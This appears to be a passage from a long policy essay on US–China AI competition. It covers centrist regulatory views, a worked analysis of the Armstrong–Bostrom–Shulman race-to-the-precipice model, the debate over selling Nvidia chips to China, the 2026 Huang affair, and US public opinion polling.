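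Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on its design. If every company had to halve its rate of improvement, their order would stay the same, which would suit Anthropic. If companies had to pause at a certain level of capability until they satisfied evaluators, the leader would have to pause first, and its rivals could catch up while it waited. The second kind of limit is harder to explain as self-interest. Amodei's plan allows both.

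Licensing raises the older worry about regulatory capture, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse him of seeking it. According to Lawfare, he has replied that rules should exempt smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. That exemption would protect most startups but not a new company that wants to challenge Anthropic directly, and such challengers matter most for competition at the frontier.

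Karpf's objection is an argument for laws, which Amodei says he also wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in November. Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents them as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state laws. This is some evidence against the charge of capture, because a company that wanted to write one convenient federal rule would normally want it to replace state laws.

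Zvi instead criticises the example Anthropic sets. Amodei says the company tries to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices because these attract employees and customers. He asks recruits who join because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. A company could set such an example without being in the lead. Zvi accepts that competitors respond this way, but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that its pursuit of superintelligence encourages other companies to pursue it too.

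### Acceleration with light rules

Other people in the centre think the country can move quickly and regulate lightly. Altman took this view in May 2025, when he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". At the same hearing Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, said she wanted to win against China. Britain's Labour government postponed a comprehensive AI bill, partly because it feared scaring off investors, and Abiri accepts that this concern was legitimate. A government that doesn't yet know which risks are serious can easily write the wrong rules, and repealing them takes time.

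People who hold this view often point to Europe, which has strict digital laws and few large technology companies. But the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri cites, blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If she is right, Europe is weak evidence of what safety rules would do in America, where startups can raise money and founders can fail without being ruined.

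Slow legislation is a problem for both kinds of centrist. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A light rule is quicker to write, but if it is weak, it may be out of date before it takes effect.

The two positions are closest on outside evaluation. An evaluator who can inspect and report but can't forbid anything causes much less delay than a licensing requirement, and can notice problems before a company releases a model. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the leading proposals in Congress by December 2026 included continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their bills with the White House's March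 framework, which asked Congress to address children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. A bill limited to those subjects would not cover loss of control, which worries Amodei most.

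## Is there a race, and does hostility make it more dangerous?

Vance and Amodei disagree about how fast to build AI, but both assume, as Biden's officials did, that the United States is in a race with China. The nationalist premise that China will build advanced AI whatever America does depends on that assumption. If the assumption is wrong, America could be taking extra risks to outpace a country that isn't racing it.

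The word "race" can mean two things. The weak claim is that the two countries compete over AI, as they do over electric cars, which almost nobody disputes. The strong claim is that both are rushing to build AGI because whoever gets there first will permanently dominate the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Americans who argue for racing usually take for granted that some technology could give a country such an advantage.

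### A story told mostly by Americans

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the strong claim began as a fiction and that the real race is between American companies. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

The history gives him some support. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to senators after a scandal over the company's handling of users'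 data, and warned them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo describes how officials, too, moved from a general concern about the misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 to a concern about China reaching AGI first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in a decisive advantage the "dominance doctrine" and takes most of its examples of that belief from people working in America, such as Aschenbrenner and Amodei. But a paper that relies on English-language statements would be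 likely to find mostly American examples.

In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might at some point become good enough at AI research for the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. He disputes the belief that China is already acting on this idea. An article in Transformer makes the same case, but it grew out of a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support. Altman may have had no evidence for a Chinese AGI project in 2017, but China could have started one since.

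### Plans, money and laboratories in China

Considerable evidence suggests that China wants to lead in AI. Abiri notes that Xi Jinping called on the country in 2018 to take the "high ground" in AI. The state-controlled Bank of China has promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. In February 2025, the e-commerce and cloud computing company Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was now its primary objective. The heads of the frontier model developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI.

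China also has techno-nationalists. The "Industrial Party", a loose group of online writers, judges nations by their factories and engineers and regards liberal politics as a distraction. Its members would find much of what Karp and Sankar say about America familiar. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his country couldn't remain a follower in AI forever, and the success of his company's model made him a national hero. But nationalists of this kind take at least as much pride in railways and chip factories as in the prospect of superintelligence.

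The government's documents mostly fit that pattern. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The state's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does say China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that is cautious wording for a national crash programme. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more literally as "general-purpose" AI, which sounds less like the end of a race.

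Transformer also stresses that Beijing hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project. This is weak evidence that China isn't racing, because Washington hasn't done so either. The comparison of budgets is better evidence. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its public share sale, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But low spending can reflect a lack of money or chips as well as a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. Those laboratories might choose differently if they had more of both.

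Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American approach to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, both argue that true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Their disagreement with Silicon Valley is about method, and the state's support for Zhu's institute suggests that China is interested in AGI.

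Measurements of the gap between the two countries' models are weak evidence of either country's intentions. Abiri's figures on the narrowing gap stop in February 2025, before several generations of newer models. Later judgements range from Yarvin's estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap to Alberto's view that China is far behind. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says Chinese laboratories follow doggedly, sometimes a bit closer and sometimes a bit further back. A close follower might be racing to overtake the leader, or it might be saving money by copying what the leader has shown to work.

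China's laboratories publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which seems inconsistent with seeking permanent dominance. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that America's loosening of its own chip controls suggests its government isn't trying to win at any cost. The strongest argument on the other side is that, as Abiri says, Beijing makes its decisions in secret. A secret programme wouldn't appear in a Five-Year Plan, just as the Manhattan Project didn't appear in Roosevelt's speeches. The evidence therefore supports a fierce commercial and industrial competition, in which some Chinese companies want AGI. It doesn't support confident claims that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence, though nobody outside the leadership can rule that out.

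American rhetoric could change that. In July 2025 Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for a conference when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, which declares a race for global dominance, undercut people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly warns that the language of a race deepens mistrust just when the two countries most need to cooperate. Both accounts come from people who favour cooperation. Even so, a government that repeatedly hears that its rival wants dominance has a reason to prepare for the worst.

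### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model to examine how much hostility between the sides matters if each does come to believe in the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh is one of the two people they thank for discussing it with them.

In the model, two teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. Each picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

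A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0 (the rival's safe win is as good as the team's own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

In the simplest version, neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when laboratories knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. They then look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither team can improve on by changing only its own choice.

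Suppose both teams have settled on the same s, so that each wins half the time. One of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth the difference, which is se. The cut therefore gains it

ε × se/μ.

But in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. That costs it

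ε/2.

The team stops cutting when the gain no longer exceeds the cost, so in equilibrium se/μ = 1/2, or

s = μ/(2e).

Since s can't be more than 1, both teams take full precautions whenever μ is at least 2e. The paper's general formula for n teams is s = μ/(en), which gives the same answer for two.

For example, if μ = 1 and e = 0.75, the formula gives s = 2/3. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 becomes one percentage point more likely to win. Each win is worth 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5 more than a loss, so the team gains 0.005. It also loses half of 0.01, or 0.005, so it has no reason to change its safety level.

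The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1, enmity of 0.5 gives no risk, 0.75 gives 33% and 1 gives 50%. Nationalism enters the model through enmity. A team that cares more about beating its rival will accept more danger to do it, and its rival, reasoning the same way, will match it.

In the model both sides hurry, so each still wins exactly half the time and only the risk changes. This alters the earlier calculation about haste, which assumed that hurrying makes a Chinese victory less likely.

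### Skill, numbers and knowledge

The value of μ matters as much as enmity. A high μ means that skill decides the race and skipping precautions helps little. If μ is 2, even teams with enmity of 1 take full precautions. If it is 0.5, the same teams face a 75% chance of disaster. Someone who thinks safety work barely slows a company down, as Abiri does, should therefore worry less about hostility than someone who thinks every test adds months of delay.

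Adding competitors increases the danger. With μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams, 50% with four and 60% with five. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the real race is between American companies, competition inside America could account for most of the danger, and a Chinese competitor would add to it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model today.

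The paper's strangest result is that knowledge is dangerous. The authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability but not their rival's, and for teams that know both. These are the probabilities of disaster that their formulas give for two teams when μ = 1:

| Enmity | Neither capability known | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
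| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Teams that know they are weak, or know their rival is close behind, have a particular reason to gamble. AI companies today know far more about their own models and their competitors' than anyone did in 2013, so the second and third columns probably describe the present better than the first. More hostility increases the danger in every column. But cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes all the risk when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', and only about a sixth of it when each team knows its own strength, so a campaign for friendlier relations wouldn't be enough under those conditions.

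The harmful knowledge in the model is about capability, so these results don't count against inspections of a rival's precautions. Two governments would need information about each other's precautions to keep an agreement, and the paper mentions such agreements as a way out of the equilibrium.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a team that falls behind can only cut corners, but a real government could also threaten its rival or sabotage its data centres. Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, have proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter either side from rushing to build superintelligence. A Lowy Institute article on nuclear deterrence argues that this fails if the first to reach AGI wins everything, because each side would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first. It calls this situation the "suicide region".

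Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether either country would actually attack. Cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another over something that looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 to avoid a shift in the balance of power. Taiwan makes a crisis more likely, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Deterrence might therefore slow the race, but it adds a danger of war that is not in the model.

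The model also leaves out safety research that the teams could share. Rendall and colleagues think such research might succeed even if treaties fail, because whichever country deployed superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. Extending the model suggests that the kind of research matters. If a discovery halved how much precautions slow a team down, the risk of disaster with two teams at enmity of 1 would fall from 50% to zero. If it instead halved the chance that a shortcut ended in disaster, the teams would take more shortcuts. At enmity of 0.75 they would drop their precautions altogether, and the risk would rise from 33% to 50%. This second result is more a warning than a forecast, because real companies have other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits.

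Both teams draw their capabilities from the same range, so neither starts with a known advantage, whereas America probably has one. The version in which both capabilities are public gives some idea of how much an advantage helps. In that version, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity. A lead of 0.25 allows a safety level of 0.5 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.25 when enmity is 1. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a healthy lead makes caution possible, and Amodei's view that democracies should slow down as far as their lead allows. It also means that the more a country fears its rival, the less safety a given lead allows.

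The model also assumes that every team knows how risky its own choices are, but real laboratories disagree about the risks. If several of them can build a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead, which Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". This could lead to disaster even when two countries are on good terms.

Perhaps the model's largest simplification is that the race ends when someone builds the first AI. Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official, rejects the idea of a single finish and a single victor in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs. Dan Wang thinks Chinese laboratories could follow closely even after an American breakthrough, unless it gave an immediate decisive advantage, and he prefers to talk about winning "the AI future". If coming second is only a temporary setback, a rival's success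 harms a country much less, so e falls even if the countries remain just as hostile. Belief in a decisive advantage raises e in the same way, which gives Ó hÉigeartaigh a reason to call the idea of such a race a dangerous fiction.

### When the hostility is justified

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, advice they sum up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs". A nationalist can answer that e, the measure of enmity, is a judgement about what would happen if the rival won, and that Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship justifies a value close to 1. Some people would put it above 1, meaning that they consider a rival's victory worse than disaster. The paper leaves out this case, but extending its formula to e = 2 gives a 75% chance of disaster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead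 than Red", and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control".

The effort to build the first atomic bomb shows that hostility toward a rival can be justified even when racing them is not. The physicists who urged Roosevelt to build the bomb feared that Hitler would get it first, and they did not exaggerate how bad that would have been. But late in 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found that the German project had barely begun to make progress. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned this, while his colleagues kept working on the bomb.

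Someone can accept that enmity is high and still oppose the race, because two governments that detest each other would gain from an agreement to take full precautions, provided each can check that the other complies. With e = 1 and μ = 1, each racing team has a 25% chance of winning safely, because half of their wins end in disaster. If both took full precautions, each would have a 50% chance.

A country might even gain by being careful alone. Suppose America binds itself to complete safety with a law its companies can't evade, while China remains as hostile as possible and chooses its best response. China no longer needs to cut as many corners to stay ahead, so it raises its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. America now wins only a third of the time, but always safely, so its chance of a safe victory rises from 25% to 33%. Even a hawk who cares only about a safe American victory would prefer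 this. The chance of disaster also falls, from 50% to 12%.

A hawk could reply that China would win two-thirds of the time, and that China would have to believe the American law was permanent. The result also reverses when cutting corners on safety speeds up development a great deal. At μ = 0.2, America's chance of a safe victory is 5% if it races and about 3% if it binds itself. The case for haste therefore depends on how much safety work slows development.

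The model also assumes that a team's own safe victory is worth 1. Rendall and colleagues point out that a monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home as well as abroad, and Amadori and colleagues doubt that the winning state would necessarily stay stable. An American who shares those doubts should value an American victory at less than 1, which narrows the gap between it and a rival's victory and lowers e.

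China's hostility matters as much as America's, and Americans can affect it. Aschenbrenner proposed that once the United States was certain to win, it should offer China a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. In the model, this is an attempt to lower China's e by making an American victory less frightening. But the offer would come after China had taken all its risks, and nothing could then force the United States to keep its promise.

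## Selling or denying chips to China

In the race model, a country with a larger lead can take more precautions. Advanced chips are a large part of America's lead, yet nationalists who want to beat China have argued both for selling them to Chinese companies and for banning the sales.

Supporters and opponents of selling chips to China disagree partly because they define winning the AI race differently. David Sacks measures victory by market share. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told him that the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

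### The case for selling

Most AI developers write their programs with Nvidia's software, which works only on Nvidia's chips, so moving to another company's chips takes time and money. Sacks and Huang want Chinese developers to keep using Nvidia's chips and software. Chinese money would then help pay for American research, and the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would have fewer customers to learn from. Huang told Trump in July 2025 that giving up the Chinese market to local rivals was a grave mistake, according to The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning its chips, software and models.

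Supporters of chip sales also cite the satellite industry as a precedent. After Congress put commercial satellites under arms-export rules in 1999, European manufacturers advertised satellites with no American parts, and American companies lost customers. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to keep new restrictions on the chip industry out of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

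The weakness of this argument is that the chips must be good enough to keep Chinese customers away from Huawei but not good enough to let China catch up. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that in July 2025 Lutnick defended sales of Nvidia's H20 chip on the grounds that it was no longer the company's fastest. Five months later, Huang said that Chinese customers wouldn't accept degraded chips and that America should offer them the most competitive chips it could. The same reasoning would justify selling China better chips whenever Huawei improves.

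China's dependence on American chips also gives Washington less power than it seems to. If the United States cut off sales in a crisis, the chips China had already bought would keep working for years.

### The case for denial

The American Enterprise Institute, the Hudson Institute and American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours industrial policy, oppose the sales. The central argument for denial is that computing power is the main limit on Chinese AI. China has plenty of engineers and electricity, but its companies can't get enough advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. Companies also need chips after training, to run experiments and serve users. The H20 was weak at training but good at running finished models, so it was more valuable than its reputation suggested.

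The argument for selling chips to China has to outweigh the reduction in America's lead. Suppose that America has 10 million advanced chips and China has 1 million, roughly the ten-to-one ratio that Abiri gives. If American companies sell China another 880,000, America's advantage falls to about 5.3 to one. If those chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers, it falls to 4.9 to one.

Now suppose that each chip sold to China prevents Huawei from making *d* comparable chips. China's net gain is then

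880,000 × (1 − d).

Selling therefore improves America's relative position in computing power only if *d* is greater than 1. That could happen over a decade if Huawei lost so many customers that it fell permanently behind, but it seems unlikely within a year or two.

DeepSeek is also the best evidence against denial, since it built a strong model while the controls were in force. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes a catch-22 in which DeepSeek either didn't need the banned chips or got them anyway. A House committee concluded that it got them, through intermediaries in Singapore. But if DeepSeek went to the trouble of smuggling chips, it must have needed them, which is a reason to enforce the controls better. A ban can also be worthwhile even if it only makes a rival's progress slower and more expensive.

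### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with Biden's restrictions. The Trump administration stopped sales of the chip to China in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July, within days of Huang's meeting with Trump. A group that included officials from Trump's first administration wrote to Lutnick that allowing the sales was "a strategic misstep".

In August the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell such chips in China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The fee fits badly with both nationalist arguments. Paying the Treasury doesn't make a chip that endangers national security any safer, and the fee leaves Nvidia less room to cut its prices to win customers from Huawei.

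Beijing then discouraged the sales itself. Lutnick's remark about addiction recalled the opium trade and offended Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. Space Daily's *Nvidia shares fall as CEO dashes hopes for China chip sales* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the government was barring large companies from buying a chip that Nvidia had made specially for China. This is the strongest evidence against the dependence argument, since a government that wants its own chip industry can stop its companies from becoming dependent on American chips.

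That November the White House still refused to allow sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and much more powerful chips. Huang visited Trump and Republican senators on 3 December. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped the meeting and said Huang wasn't an "objective, credible source" on chip sales, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Later that month Trump allowed exports of the H200, then Nvidia's second-best AI chip, in return for 25% of the revenue, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). By export officials' measure, the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20.

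It is unclear how many H200s reached China. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), a tabloid account of the records, notes that they covered both Nvidia and AMD chips and don't establish that the chips were delivered. Testimony in July 2026 described H200 exports as "minimal". The records and the testimony could both be accurate if Chinese companies obtained approval but didn't complete their purchases. Senator Elizabeth Warren claimed at the December hearing that Nvidia had sold China "nearly a million advanced chips". Her figure is close to the number approved, but the approvals don't show that this many chips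 were sold.

By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China. In the three months to October it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has been more hawkish than Trump. In 2025 Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, tried to add the GAIN AI Act to the defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and Congress dropped it.

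Three other bills did better in 2026:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would let Congress review export licences. In the original House version, the Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain sales. Congress could then block one by passing a joint resolution, which a president can veto.
- **The Chip Security Act** would act against smuggling by making it easier to track where chips go.
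- **The MATCH Act** would press American allies to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). In July lawmakers moved to add all three bills to the defence bill, and the Chinese government objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The White House helped draft parts of the bills but hadn't endorsed them by November (The Korea Times, 2026, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*).

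On 3 December Scott gave the last approval needed for the bills to go into the final defence package, which both houses still had to pass. The package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Officials could still allow H200 sales case by case, so the package falls well short of the total ban that American Compass wants.

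### The Nvidia affair

Scott approved the bills just before he opened a hearing about Huang. On 29 October 2026 The New York Times had reported that American officials believed Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was passing information to Beijing. She is not related to Jensen Huang. According to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026), Jensen Huang told staff on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife. He resigned on 12 November, after the Times reported a relationship with an Nvidia executive who reported to him.

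Jensen Huang testified that his relationship with Alice Huang lasted from late 2024 until early 2026, and that he hadn't disclosed it to Nvidia's board or the government. In June 2025 Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia wouldn't sell to, though Jensen Huang said he learned of this only later. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that he also told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it."

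The most serious claims remain allegations. In November the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about whether Alice Huang was a spy, and Beijing denies that she was. Jensen Huang says he didn't believe she was one and never gave her confidential information. The department is also investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls. The company denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang said he had found no proof that it smuggled chips. The department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but a person familiar with the investigations told NPR that officials don't regard Nvidia as a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

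Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors in mid-November that the board did not intend to bring Huang back as CEO. Trump then publicly called for his return, and on 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that senior government officials had given the board "input" and that it was confident his return posed no national security risk. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Trump took credit, saying, "I believe my intervention was very important." Huang testified that Vance had also called him and offered government assurances to the board.

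Ajker Patrika's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* notes that Nvidia hasn't said which officials it consulted or what they told the board. Trump also had money at stake. Mediafax's *Trump a câștigat până la 15 milioane de dolari din acțiunile Nvidia*, a Romanian report citing the Financial Times, says his disclosures are consistent with his owning up to 370,000 Nvidia shares on 30 September. The shares rose about 31% on the day Huang returned, which would have added about $15 million to the value of a holding that size. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove motive, and Huang testified that Trump asked for nothing in return.

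Trump defended his decision on nationalist grounds, saying that the country needed Huang's leadership and that losing his brainpower would be a bigger threat than his relationship with a suspected spy. Republican senators also appealed to the national interest, but to criticize Huang. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska told him "you don't have credibility here", and Katie Britt of Alabama called him arrogant. Republican senators rarely break with Trump so openly, which suggests that few of them support the sales when they have to defend that position in public.

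The affair has little bearing on whether selling chips is wise. Huang was already arguing in May 2023, more than a year before he says the relationship began, that China would build its own chips if it couldn't buy American ones. His testimony is more useful on enforcement. He testified that Nvidia's supply chain makes it difficult, if not impossible, to know where every chip ends up, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. But in the days before the hearing, Nvidia had begun requiring customers to use software that tracks its chips, so it evidently thinks it can now learn more about where they go.

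### The American Compass survey

In May 2026, months before the scandal, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 people for American Compass (2026) and weighted the results to represent registered voters. It first asked whether America should sell AI chips to China, giving an argument for each side. It then offered a compromise, selling only chips a year or two behind the best, and combined the two answers:

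| Group | Ban all sales | Sell only less advanced chips | Sell the most advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 58% | 33% | 9% |
| Democrats | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| Independents | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Republicans | 67% | 29% | 4% |

American Compass campaigns for a total ban, and the wording of its survey may have favored one. The questions described America as "far ahead" and included the claim that China would never let an American company control its market. Respondents heard that selling older chips would still push China to develop its own, but not that a total ban could do the same. The margin of error is about three points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the survey can't show that most Democrats want a ban.

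Even allowing for these problems, few Americans want to sell China the best chips. But the race doesn't seem to be their main reason. American Compass asked respondents who favoured restrictions to pick the best argument for restrictions, and fewer than one in five chose building the biggest possible lead. Among those who wanted a total ban, 44% chose the danger of an authoritarian government having AI. Most respondents also wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation with China, including 55% of those the think tank classed as strong China hawks.

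### Facts that would decide the question

The most important question is whether Huawei is short of factories or customers. If it can already sell every chip it makes, American exports add to China's total and *d* is close to zero. If it has chips it can't sell, competition from Nvidia could slow it down. Huawei's output and unsold stock would show which is true, as would the purchases of Chinese laboratories that are free to buy from either company. Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia make unsold Huawei chips less likely, because they guarantee Huawei customers whatever Washington does.

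The effect of selling chips to China also depends on whether Nvidia can make more of them. In July 2025 its manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, had no spare capacity, and new H20s could have taken nine months to produce. When factories are full, a chip sold to China is one an American company can't buy, and the sale brings in little extra money for research. The Chinese market isn't essential to Nvidia in any case. Customers based in China accounted for about 8% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to Observer.

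Denial works only if it keeps computing power from China. Phenomenal World mentions a $1 billion black market in banned chips. At $25,000 each, that would be 40,000 chips, less than 5% of the number that the Commerce Department approved for export by May 2026. On those figures, even a ban that some smugglers evaded would deny China far more chips than it let through. But Chinese companies can also rent American chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for some shipments to those data centres. If renting is easy and widespread, a ban on sales will achieve much less.

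The answer also depends on when AI becomes decisive. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, the chips China has in 2027 matter much more than Huawei's market share in 2035. Sacks's policy makes more sense if the competition will last for decades and no one gains a permanent advantage. The evidence so far favours denial, mainly because Beijing has shown that it won't accept the dependence that the sales were supposed to create. Its refusal to buy also limits the harm from selling, though that would change if Chinese officials decided they needed the chips.

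Hostility is the main drawback of denying China chips that this comparison omits. Suppose that, in the race model where both sides' strength is known, export controls increase America's lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.9. America's safety level, which is its lead divided by enmity, stays at one-third, so the controls do not make America more cautious.

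## What voters and legislators think, by party and ideology

Donald Trump, Ted Cruz and David Sacks have argued that strict AI rules would make America lose its lead over China. Most Americans want their country to lead, but most voters choose strict rules when a pollster makes them pick between the two. Republicans care more than Democrats about leading and less about rules, although the parties are further apart on immigration and the economy than on AI.

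Polls usually record people's party but not their ideology. They count a libertarian Republican who wants no AI laws together with a populist Republican who wants the government to approve new models, so they give only indirect evidence of what each camp on the right thinks.

### Leadership against safety

In spring 2025 the research institute RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more. RAND concluded that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest America must win.

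In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question, with answers in words instead of numbers. Its report, *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), found that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. These results are close to RAND's, in which about 44% of respondents chose 9 or 10.

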